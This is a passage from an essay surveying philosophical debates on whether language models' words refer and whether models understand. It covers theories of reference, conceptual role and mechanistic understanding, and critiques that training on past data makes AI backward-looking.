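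Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the reaction that ended the Reign of Terror. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to the French revolutionary Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the reference cannot come from the training text. An even clearer case would be a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because those parts did not exist until the model made them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but had not tested it thoroughly.

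Perhaps people supply the reference at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rate answers during post-training.** They suspect that a model without this stage could coin names about as well.
- **The model's builders.** Two teams could build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to hold conversations. It would be odd if only the second team's model wrote meaningful text.
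- **The user.** A random text generator could happen to produce the same request, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** This is the candidate they find most promising, but a reader could make equal sense of the same words if the wind had formed them in sand.

Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest giving up the idea that the model is only a library. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. We say that a woman bought coffee because she wanted some. An explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated and hardly more accurate. An apple has no desire to fall, because gravity explains its movements better than a desire would. If the best explanation of GPT-4's answer is that it intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, on this theory it did intend that. Lederman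 and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions, but they don't claim that the theory is true.

Interpretationism seems to imply that Block's lookup table has a mind, because beliefs would also explain the table's answers, even though it only retrieves stored conversations. Pepp avoids this problem by suggesting that coining a name requires only a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, but it is not obvious how to tell whether a model has that ability.

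It is also doubtful that GPT-4 had Robespierre in mind from the start. The pamphlet clue better fits Emmanuel Sieyès, who wrote *What Is the Third Estate?* in 1789 and outlived the Revolution by decades. A person playing this game chooses someone before giving the first clue, but a model might settle on someone only as the clues accumulate. One could test this by rerunning the model many times from just after the pamphlet clue. If the remaining clues often led to Sieyès or someone else, ascribing to the model an intention to describe Robespierre would predict its behaviour badly, and an interpretationist would have no reason to do so.

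### Meaning from a web of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Justice" has no object we can point to, and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms have meaning. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" is not tied to a list of objects, because we would still recognise a country's stamps if it made them of glass or replaced them with radio tags inside the envelope. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

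On this view, the meaning of "stamp" depends on its links with payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call a concept's relations to other concepts its conceptual role. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because a change in one concept affects the concepts linked to it. Similarly, few people can say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can learn from the equation F = ma how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another, and that gives each term part of its meaning.

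A model can learn conceptual roles from text because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They add that we can find out which concepts a model has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training objective or data.

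*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick typed small grids of characters and marked one position in each. They showed GPT-3, a model from 2020, a few grids labelled with words such as "left" or "north", and it could then label new ones. It could do this even when they rotated the directions, so it could not simply repeat familiar pairings of words and positions. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions relate, and needed only a few examples to connect the words with the grid.

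Critics object that if a word's meaning depends on all its links to other concepts, then any new belief about stamps changes the meaning of "stamp", and perhaps of every other word. Two people with different beliefs about stamps could not disagree about them, because they would be talking about different things. Piantadosi and Hill describe such changes as enriching a word's meaning. "Water" meant something before chemists discovered its composition, and the discovery added to that meaning. To complete this reply, they would have to say which links two people must share to have the same concept. But human concepts raise the same difficulty, so it is no special reason to deny that models have concepts.

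A more serious problem is that relations between words do not determine what would make a sentence true. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, "water" has the same links to rivers, rain and thirst as it has here, but it refers to a different liquid. A description of a room would also fit the room's mirror image if "left" meant right and "right" meant left. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many webs of concepts are consistent, so something other than consistency must connect ours with our world.

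Piantadosi and Hill can accept this for words like "water", because they allow that reference is part of some concepts' roles. They could combine their theory with Kripke's and Putnam's, so that the chain of use determines which liquid "water" refers to and the web explains what someone who uses the word well understands. This combination seems more plausible than either theory alone, since Luke, with his one false belief, hardly understands who Peano was.

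The third objection draws on the version of the theory that Block published in 1986, in which, according to Millière and Buckner, conceptual roles mediate between what a system senses and what it does. A model that only reads and writes text has no senses and does not act in any straightforward way. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even a theory based on inference needs some contact with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". This objection applies more to text-only models than to current systems that process images and operate tools, though Durt would say that these systems still only relate data to other data.

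Millière and Buckner also ask whether a model's statistical links are inferences. A person who infers "It is a fish" from "It is a stamp" has made a mistake. If a model merely assigns a high probability to one sentence following another, it is unclear in what sense that link could be wrong. A theory of meaning for models therefore has to explain how their internal states could be wrong.

### Giving internal states a job

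Coelho Mollo and Millière take their explanation from theories of how brain states come to represent things. On these theories, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it has no such function, so it cannot be mistaken. A state in a frog's brain that usually responds to flies has the function of detecting them, because detecting flies helped the frog's ancestors to survive. It is therefore mistaken when a bee sets it off. A state can also acquire a function through learning during an animal's life.

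Models meet the condition about information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in a chain of testimony like this.

The condition about a job is harder to meet. Pretraining takes no account of truth. If the text wrongly says that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem, "Peano" is still the right prediction. Patrick Butlin therefore doubts that next-token prediction can give a model's states a job that concerns the world. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he thinks externalism supports reference for chatbots, though not for language models as such.

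Coelho Mollo and Millière largely share the doubt about pretraining and base their argument on post-training. People rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, so an answer's success depends partly on the world. Training strengthens the internal states that help to produce true answers, which gives those states the function of tracking facts. They can have this function even if they perform it badly, just as an animal that keeps mistaking rustling leaves for a predator still represents predators.

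If this is right, a model does not need a camera or a body for its words to be about things, and having both would not be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would learn a great deal about how sights go with sounds and movements, but its only task would still be to predict the next piece of a recording.

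Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that this kind of post-training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its representation of language largely unchanged. He points out that early GPT models handled meaning about as well without such training. Lederman and Mahowald likewise find it implausible that a model's text should be meaningless before this stage and meaningful after it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a thing's function depends on its history. For example, a stone that looks exactly like a prehistoric hand axe is not a tool if a river shaped it. This reply is consistent, but it implies that two models could give identical answers through identical internal processes and only one model's answers would be about the world.

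It is also unclear what function post-training gives a model's internal states. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, so if they share a false belief, training rewards the model for repeating it. The internal states may then have the function of tracking the raters' opinions, just as one might say that the frog's state detects small dark moving things rather than flies. Reinforcement learning against a checker avoids this problem in some areas, such as programming, because whether a program runs or crashes doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. But that would ground the model's states about programs, and it is not clear how far the grounding extends to its words for rivers and trees.

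### Meaningful words without understanding

Most of these theories do not include the claim that a model understands its words. Luke's message is about Peano, yet he need not understand what incompleteness is. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Lederman and Mahowald are open to the idea that models do not understand the meaningful text they produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they do not address whether models understand language. Emma Borg, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, argues that a model's sentences inherit content even though the model lacks what conscious understanding requires.

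Conceptual role theory comes closest to a claim about understanding, because it requires the model to contain the web of connections between concepts and to use it. Someone who can reason from stamps to letters, prices and deliveries has much of what we ordinarily mean by understanding the word "stamp". In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of researchers on language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. "Some non-trivial sense" is vague, so those who agreed may have had different theories in mind.

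| Theory | What it requires | Does a current model meet it? | What "understands" would amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | A chain of use from the thing to the model's word, within a community of speakers | It has the chain for many names and nouns; its membership of the community is in dispute | Something more than reference, since Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him |
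| Derived meaning (Lederman and Mahowald) | Words from human text, in an order that depends on that text being intelligible | Yes for most sentences; names that it coins need another explanation | Nothing, if the model is only a library; for an interpretationist, having the beliefs that best explain its answers |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Internal states that relate to each other as human concepts do | Partly, and perhaps more fully if it also uses images and tools | Drawing the right inferences with a concept, which is a matter of degree |
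| Function through training (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | States that carry information about things and have the job of doing so | It has the information indirectly; critics dispute the job | Something more than grounded states, which may be a step towards it |

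## The view that understanding must be judged mechanism by mechanism

Each theory in the previous section sets a requirement for language models in general, such as a place in a chain of use or a web of concepts. Some researchers think we can't say in general whether even a single model understands, because it may work out one answer and reach the next by a shortcut. They want to know what inside the model produces each kind of answer.

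### More than one kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, suggest that machines may have a kind of understanding that differs from ours. They describe human understanding as relying on concepts, which are compact mental models of how things work and what causes what. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explained the motion of the planets more concisely than Ptolemy's system of circles moving on other circles. People can form such concepts from little data. Language models can instead store an enormous number of correlations.

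A model can do well on a test of understanding by relying on correlations. BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans at choosing which of two statements fits an argument. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice is between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

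Mitchell and Krakauer nevertheless ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if a model's correlations gave it the same abilities that concepts give people. They compare kinds of understanding to species that suit different environments. Statistical models would do best on problems that require a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people would do best where knowledge is scarce but the causes are clear. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer do not define understanding or say how to test for it.

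In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply a similar idea within a single model. They distinguish understanding of concepts, facts and principles. A model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge if different descriptions and pictures of the bridge all activate the same internal state. It grasps a fact if it connects such states, as when the state for Michael Jordan activates the one for basketball. It grasps a principle if it has a general procedure, such as one for addition, instead of memorised sums. The same model can have all of these and still answer many questions from memory, so Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism performs a given task.

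### "It's only doing statistics"

Some critics conclude, without examining a model's mechanisms, that it cannot understand because it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this inference the redescription fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, but it can produce harmony. Brain activity consists of neurons firing, and we don't conclude from this that brains cannot think. The critics need to add the premise that a system of this kind cannot have the ability in question.

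A real limit on what a model can do sometimes follows from a low-level description of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite a mathematical result that networks of the usual design cannot solve many problems with a long sequence of steps if they must answer immediately. This limit does not apply in the same way when the model can write out intermediate working.

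Exposing the fallacy removes one reason to deny that models understand, but it gives no reason to think they do. A piano is made of hammers and strings whether or not it is in tune, so we can't judge how it sounds from that description alone.

### The doctor who must decide whether to trust a diagnosis

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) sorts the debate into three camps. Anthropomorphisers freely apply words such as "understand" to models. Deflationists reject those words and describe models in mathematical or statistical terms. Indifferentists see no point in asking whether models understand, because they think only a model's answers matter, not how it reaches them.

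Queloz and Beckmann's classification is rough, since it places Mandelkern and Linzen among the anthropomorphisers, although those two argued only that a model's words refer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever fit the label better. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that we reliably recognise when a model has answered a question, and that this entitles us to ascribe to it the beliefs and intentions that answering involves, without inspecting the model first.

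Queloz and Beckmann direct what they call the reintroduction argument against the deflationists and indifferentists. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. She could base her trust on several kinds of information:

1. **A mathematical description of the model.** The description is accurate, but it fits a correct diagnosis and an absurd one equally well. In both cases, the network turns text into numbers, transforms them and produces probabilities.
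2. **A benchmark score.** Two models can both score 95% on a set of diagnostic problems, one by tracking how diseases cause symptoms and the other by exploiting cues in the wording. The score does not tell her which kind of model she has.
3. **A track record in similar cases.** To use it, she must know which past cases are similar in the ways that matter. That depends on which disease the patient has and how it works, which is what she is trying to find out.
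4. **The process behind the answer.** She can ask whether the diagnosis would change if the medically important facts changed, whether it would survive a rewording, and whether it fits what the model says about the disease's course and treatment.

The questions in the last step closely match philosophers' accounts of understanding. Some philosophers define it as grasping what would happen if the causes were different, and others as seeing how things fit together. A deflationist could say that the doctor should trust only "pattern matching that tracks the structure of the disease". Queloz and Beckmann reply that this restates the distinction between understanding and parroting. They conclude that any vocabulary precise enough to guide the doctor's trust will reintroduce the concept of understanding.

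### Would good statistics be enough?

Statistics can offer more than a single score. Suppose the model attaches a probability to each diagnosis, and in a large trial the diagnoses it rated at 90% were right nine times out of ten. The doctor then knows how likely this patient's diagnosis is to be right, without anyone having looked inside the model. Medicine often relies on evidence that a treatment works before anyone knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

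Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the 90% is an average over the patients in the trial, and the model may do much worse on unusual patients. A statistician can also look for this problem, by measuring how far the patient differs from those in the trial and checking whether irrelevant changes alter the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann would count these checks as tests for understanding, because they take robust success to be one of its marks. But a thermometer can pass similar checks without understanding fever. Its reading rises with the patient's temperature and stays the same if the nurse changes her uniform.

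The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. When a case is so unusual that past results are a poor guide, the doctor needs evidence about the process behind the answer, but she does not have to call what she finds "understanding". In routine cases, a good trial may be enough.

### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann also disagree with the anthropomorphisers, because they think our ordinary concept of understanding assumes too much unity. If a student can explain how to solve an equation, we expect that she can also solve one and spot mistakes in someone else's solution. This inference usually works for people, but Queloz and Beckmann consider it unreliable for language models.

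The reason is that many components contribute to a network's output, and none coordinates the rest. At each layer, components take information from a shared internal state and add their results to it. Some carry out general procedures, while others supply memorised phrases or crude rules of thumb. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement polyphony and compare it to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next day's panel. The jury delivers one verdict, although no juror has followed the whole case.

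The components that explain a method can differ from those that carry it out. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. In another study, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme requires the first and third lines to rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, correctly said that these words do not rhyme.

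Polyphony also makes it harder to interpret what researchers find inside a model. Finding a crude rule does not show that the whole process is unsound, because the model may combine that rule with other mechanisms. In Claude's sum, neither the rough estimate nor the last digit would have been enough, but together they gave 95. By contrast, if a pupil relies only on the rule of adding whenever a problem contains the word "more", his teacher can reasonably conclude that he does not understand the problem. Researchers also cannot conclude that a model lacks understanding just because a good mechanism they have identified is inactive, since the model may contain another that does the same job.

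### Sound circuitry in control of the answer

Queloz and Beckmann propose a concept of understanding for such systems. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a procedure. They call circuitry "sound" if its internal states and procedures mirror the parts of a subject that matter to a task, and if it reliably produces right answers because of this match. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case activates sound circuitry, the model applies that circuitry correctly, and the circuitry controls the output.

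Suppose a model has a sound procedure for multiplication and someone asks it for the total daily dose of a patient who takes 250 mg three times a day. The model could still answer wrongly because the wording fails to activate the procedure, because other components pass it the wrong number, or because a memorised link between the drug and its most common dose outweighs the result. A harder problem might also need more intermediate working than the model's settings allow. An observer who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the model lacks the procedure altogether.

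Queloz and Beckmann therefore separate the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably it controls the model's output. An addition procedure that works only for small numbers is shallow, even if the model always uses it. A fully general procedure that the model often fails to use is deep but has a weak hold. Both models will get some sums wrong, but they need different remedies. The first may need more pretraining, while post-training may be enough for the second.

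Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, doubts that circuits can explain a whole model, because even a complete list of an engine's parts is not a theory of the engine. Queloz and Beckmann can accept this, since they judge understanding one task at a time and specify the range of cases. A more serious difficulty is that their account faces part of the problem they raise about track records. Experts can check in advance whether a model's circuitry mirrors a well-known disease. But a doctor who doesn't yet know which disease a patient has can't tell whether the case has activated the right circuitry. By inspecting the model, the doctor could still learn that it reasoned from symptoms to a disease instead of matching phrases, which would be useful but would not guarantee the right diagnosis.

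In practice, she usually cannot inspect the model, and researchers cannot fully reverse-engineer the largest ones. Queloz and Beckmann suggest indirect tests for such cases, such as trying unfamiliar problems and changing relevant or irrelevant details. A statistician could recommend the same tests without using the word "understanding".

### Is this still understanding?

A pocket calculator poses a problem for the new concept. Its circuits mirror the structure of arithmetic, activate reliably when given a sum, and control what appears on the display. Queloz and Beckmann write about neural networks, but their reason for trusting sound circuitry seems to apply to the calculator too. In their earlier paper, they credited a tiny network with understanding the principle of the one kind of addition it does. A critic could take this as proof that they are no longer talking about understanding.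 Searle, for example, would say that the man in his Chinese room could carry out every step of a sound circuit without understanding anything.

They can reply that they deliberately changed the concept to help people decide when to trust a model, and that a calculator does deserve trust with sums. But this reply does not address much of what the sceptics were arguing about. Someone who says that a model does not mean anything by "pain", or that nothing matters to it, is not predicting that it will make mistakes, so the objection would stand even if sound circuitry made the model a reliable source on pain.

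Critics have a weaker case if they reject the new concept only because a model's mechanisms differ from ours. Millière and Rathkopf call this attitude mechanistic chauvinism. If a model has learned a general method of addition, they argue, it is competent at addition even if no person adds that way. They accept human abilities as a sensible starting point, but not that every competent system must share our methods.

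Other critics object that human minds also consist of many mechanisms. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and different pathways in the brain can support the same ability. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models show the same bias. Many people discover how little they understand a familiar device only when somebody asks them to explain it. If we still say that people understand things despite all this, it is unclear why models need a special concept of understanding.

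Queloz and Beckmann agree that human minds are polyphonic, but say that we have learned to coordinate their parts. Someone who half remembers Kepler's laws can try to predict a planet's position on paper and correct her mistakes until what she remembers fits together. In 2025, they gave people's ability to override rules of thumb as a reason to trust human minds more than models. Their later paper describes evidence that models can become better coordinated too. Researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model, and found that the base model could already plan, check and backtrack. They then closed most of the gap between the two models by adding a simple program that chose which of these the base model should do next.

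## The view that training on the past makes AI backward-looking

The doctor in the previous section wants a model to recognise an already known disease. Some critics accept that models can be good at this but argue that they can do little more, because everything they learn comes from records of the past. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue this most fully in *Theory Is All You Need*. They were answering researchers who expected AI to take over business decisions, or even science. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) reported that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

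### Prediction from data and reasoning from theory

Felin and Holweg accept that a model writes sentences nobody has written before. They call this compositional novelty, and think it consists of new ways of saying old things. Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind language models, for translation, and Felin and Holweg regard a language model as a generalised translator, which says the same thing in different words. Experts rarely learn anything from an encyclopaedia article about their own field, and Felin and Holweg expect them to learn no more from a model.

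Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything written up to then. Most of its astronomy would come from Aristotle, Ptolemy and textbooks that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Copernicus had published the rival theory in 1543, but few texts supported it. They argue that the model would call Galileo's view delusional, because it can judge a claim only by how often the claim appears in its training text. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular among educated people.

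Felin and Holweg argue that people can start from a belief that the data do not yet support, which they call a data–belief asymmetry. The usual standard of rationality is that the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it, but they object that this standard doesn't explain where new evidence comes from. Someone with an unsupported belief can develop a causal theory of what would have to happen for the belief to come true. They can then use the theory to design an experiment that produces the data. A prediction system works in the opposite direction, from existing data to a prediction and then a decision.

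Their main example is the aeroplane. They argue that before 1903, anyone who matched belief to evidence would have concluded that a heavier-than-air machine could not carry a person in powered flight. Inventors had failed for centuries, and the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died after a crash in 1896. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the largest struggled to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation". After Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in front of a crowd in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew before the end of that year.

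Wilbur Wright had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville studied much of the same evidence as the doubters but asked different questions about it. LeConte had considered how much birds weigh, whereas the Wrights watched how birds position their wings when they turn. They also examined Lilienthal's records to find out why he had failed. They concluded that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel, measured how wings of various shapes performed at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. No library held these measurements, and the brothers knew what to measure because they had a theory of flight.

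Felin and Sako call this "counter-to-data" reasoning in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a later column in *Communications of the ACM*. Their example is Airbnb, whose founders believed that travellers would stay in strangers' homes, although investors and hotel experts saw no evidence for this. The founders reasoned that the obstacle was a lack of trust, which something like a ratings system might overcome, and they built a business that tested the idea. Felin and Sako argue that AI is necessarily backward-looking because its outputs are a function of its inputs, which are past data. They conclude that nobody can automate the steps from a contrary belief to an experiment.

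Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite ARC puzzles, which people solved much better than any model at the time, but GPT-6 Astra has since matched or beaten the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Their evidence about investors holds up better. Venture capital firms that use machine learning tend to choose startups that resemble earlier ones, and these are less likely to become major successes. But this may only be a result of training the systems to recognise past winners.

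### Why Einstein had no error to correct

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that models lack one particular kind of reasoning. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing deduction, induction and abduction, which a wet street can illustrate:

| Reasoning | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain wets the street, and it rained last night. | The street is wet. |
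| Induction | After many rainy nights, the street was wet. | Rain wets the street. |
| Abduction | Rain wets the street, and the street is wet. | It rained last night. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction might infer from a wet street that it rained, but a street cleaner could also have left the street wet. Abduction can also introduce a rule that nobody has thought of, which Zahavy considers essential to scientific invention. He thinks that models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

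He bases his case on general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Newton's theory already fitted the observations extremely well. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Einstein instead imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and that a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, although no measurement required him to.

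Zahavy concedes that a model could have noticed the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and the newer theories of electromagnetic fields. He also accepts that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have derived the equations of general relativity, and that it might have caught an error that delayed Einstein for two years. But he doubts that it could have come up with those assumptions, because it has never experienced falling. He suggests giving AI systems simulators with consistent physics, in which they could act and observe the consequences.

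The argument about errors is mistaken because pretraining reduces errors in predicting text, not the motion of planets. The accuracy of Newton's theory therefore does not limit what a trained model can write. Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because they come with too few examples for induction and no instructions to deduce from. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra already makes such leaps when it works out the rules of an unfamiliar game. This leaves only his claim that some leaps need physical experience, or a simulation of it.

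Abduction can also produce false explanations. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune in 1846. He later proposed another, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in the orbit of Mercury, but Vulcan did not exist. A system that could make abductive leaps would still need a way to tell true explanations from false ones.

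### Obedient students and mirrors

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that companies are building "very obedient students" and testing them on questions with known answers. He compares models to the student he once was. He got top marks because he could predict what examiners would ask, then found as a doctoral student that he had few ideas of his own and rarely questioned what he had learned. He contrasts such students with Copernicus, who went against almost everything he had been taught when he proposed that the Earth moves.

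Wolf blames incentives rather than the systems' basic design. He says models will not produce scientific revolutions until developers find a way to reward them for questioning their own knowledge, which leaves open that developers could succeed. He also expected AI to write a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said in advance that this would not be the kind of breakthrough he meant. Refuting him would therefore take a model that overturned an accepted theory, not just strong results on existing problems.

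The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror of recorded human behaviour. She told Nautilus that a reflection of a mind is no more a mind than the face in a bathroom mirror is a second face. In her book *The AI Mirror*, quoted in Technology and Society's *Book Review*, she adds that these mirrors point backwards and calls AI tools "profoundly conservative seers". She worries about people using them to decide about the future. Suppose a company that has rarely promoted women trains software on its past appointments and uses it to choose managers. The software may recommend few women, and its recommendations will become the next set of records.

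Vallor's warning applies whether or not a model can prove a new theorem. A system could be inventive in mathematics and still reproduce old prejudices in hiring if a company asked it to predict whom managers would have chosen. Better software would only predict those choices more accurately.

### People also learn from the past

Felin and Sako's premise, that a system's outputs are a function of its inputs, does not distinguish models from people. The Wright brothers' thoughts also depended on their brains and on what they had read, seen and tried. The premise also does not imply that the outputs are old. A calculator's output is a function of its input, but the calculator can display a product that nobody has written down. The critics need a further premise, either about the particular function a model computes or about something people have that models lack.

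Felin and Holweg say that a model imitates its training text and favours what is frequent there, whereas people produce more than their inputs can explain. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, while the training text of a leading model in early 2024 had around 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times as many. Yet the child says things that do not closely resemble anything she has heard. Felin and Holweg agree with the linguist Noam Chomsky that she builds something like a theory of her language. They also cite Peirce's view that the human mind is naturally adapted to imagining correct theories of some kinds.

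The comparison is good evidence that people bring something to learning that lets them learn from less data. But Felin and Holweg say that this capacity has evolutionary origins, and natural selection favours traits that succeeded in the past. If an evolved tendency can help people guess what nobody has yet observed, then being shaped by the past doesn't in itself prevent such guesses. The critics would have to show that training cannot give a model similar tendencies, and the fact that models need more data doesn't show this.

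Calling a model backward-looking can mean that it cannot output anything new, that it cannot hold a belief that most of its training data contradicts, or that it cannot choose the experiment that would show such a belief to be right. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

### Can a model output anything new?

Felin and Holweg say that models cannot generate new knowledge except by fluke. The usual reply is that recombining old ideas can produce a discovery. A thousand known techniques can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and nobody has tried most of them. Wolf's own example of a breakthrough, CRISPR gene editing, fits this description. Biologists knew CRISPR as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. One could say that they overturned an assumption about what CRISPR was for, or that they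 combined a known mechanism with a known goal.

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) accepts that models recombine ideas but argues that the greatest breakthroughs contradict several widely held beliefs at once. The first iPhone, for example, had no physical keyboard or removable battery, and it had a glass screen when most phones used plastic. McBride thinks a model asked in 2006 for an innovative phone would have suggested something like an improved BlackBerry, because models give high probabilities to common continuations and the software that picks tokens usually ignores the rare ones.

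But a new idea does not need rare words. "A moving clock runs slow" is a radical claim in ordinary English. A low probability also matters less if the model can try many times. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the right idea. A single answer will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that at least one of three million independent attempts will contain it is

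1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Someone would then have to pick out the iPhone from three million candidate designs, and nobody in 2006 had a program that could do that. In mathematics, a program can pick out the correct candidates by checking each proof. New mathematical results are the strongest evidence against the claim that models cannot produce anything new (see *Can models reach what their training data did not contain?*).

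### Can a model hold a belief against its data?

The 1633 thought experiment leaves out the fact that a model's predictions depend on the preceding text, not only on which view is most common in its training text. If the training text included enough of Copernicus's writing, the model could learn to continue "According to Copernicus, the centre of the universe is" with "the sun", however many other texts put the Earth there. It could therefore learn to argue for either side, and post-training would largely determine which side it took when asked for its own opinion. Researchers can now test these claims with models trained only on old texts.

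*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) makes a related reply with a small demonstration. Claude 3 Sonnet answered no when asked whether an ordinary table is conscious. But when prompted to act as a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, it speculated that the table might have some rudimentary awareness.

This shows that a model can state an unsupported belief on request, but not that it can tell which unsupported belief is worth stating. McBride raises this problem when he considers whether users could tell a model to reject an accepted theory. In 1905, they would have had to know which theories to reject and how. Felin and Holweg could add that people show the strength of a belief by acting on it. The Wrights kept working for years at considerable risk, whereas a sentence in the prompt changed Claude's view of tables.

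However, a discoverer probably does not have to believe more than the evidence supports. Suppose someone in 1900 gave a design for a flying machine a 2% chance of working, a test cost $1,000, and success was worth $1 million. The test would have been worth $20,000 on average, so even someone who expected it to fail had good reason to carry it out. Felin and Holweg can reply that people without conviction rarely persist after repeated failures. That may well be true of people, but a system instructed to keep testing unlikely ideas would not need conviction.

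Felin and Holweg also chose the flight example knowing that it had succeeded. They admit that they selected it opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also defied the scientific consensus and built devices to prove it wrong. If 1,000 people hold contrarian beliefs and ten of them are right, a model that always gives the consensus view will be right 990 times. It will miss ten discoveries, which could matter more than all the mistakes it avoids, but a model that always gives the contrarian view would be useless.

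The evidence in 1903 was also less one-sided than the example suggests. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before his death, and one of Langley's unmanned, steam-powered aircraft had flown more than half a mile in 1896. Felin and Holweg themselves report that the Wrights grew more confident as they studied the mechanics of flight. The brothers may have judged the evidence better than Kelvin did, rather than believing something it contradicted. In that case, their advantage was knowing which evidence mattered and how to get more.

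### Can a model choose the right experiment?

A model that only produces text cannot measure the lift of a wing. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need”* concedes that a system unable to act on its environment cannot gain new knowledge of it. But it argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. A model that can learn to predict a suitable next word might therefore learn to predict a suitable next action.

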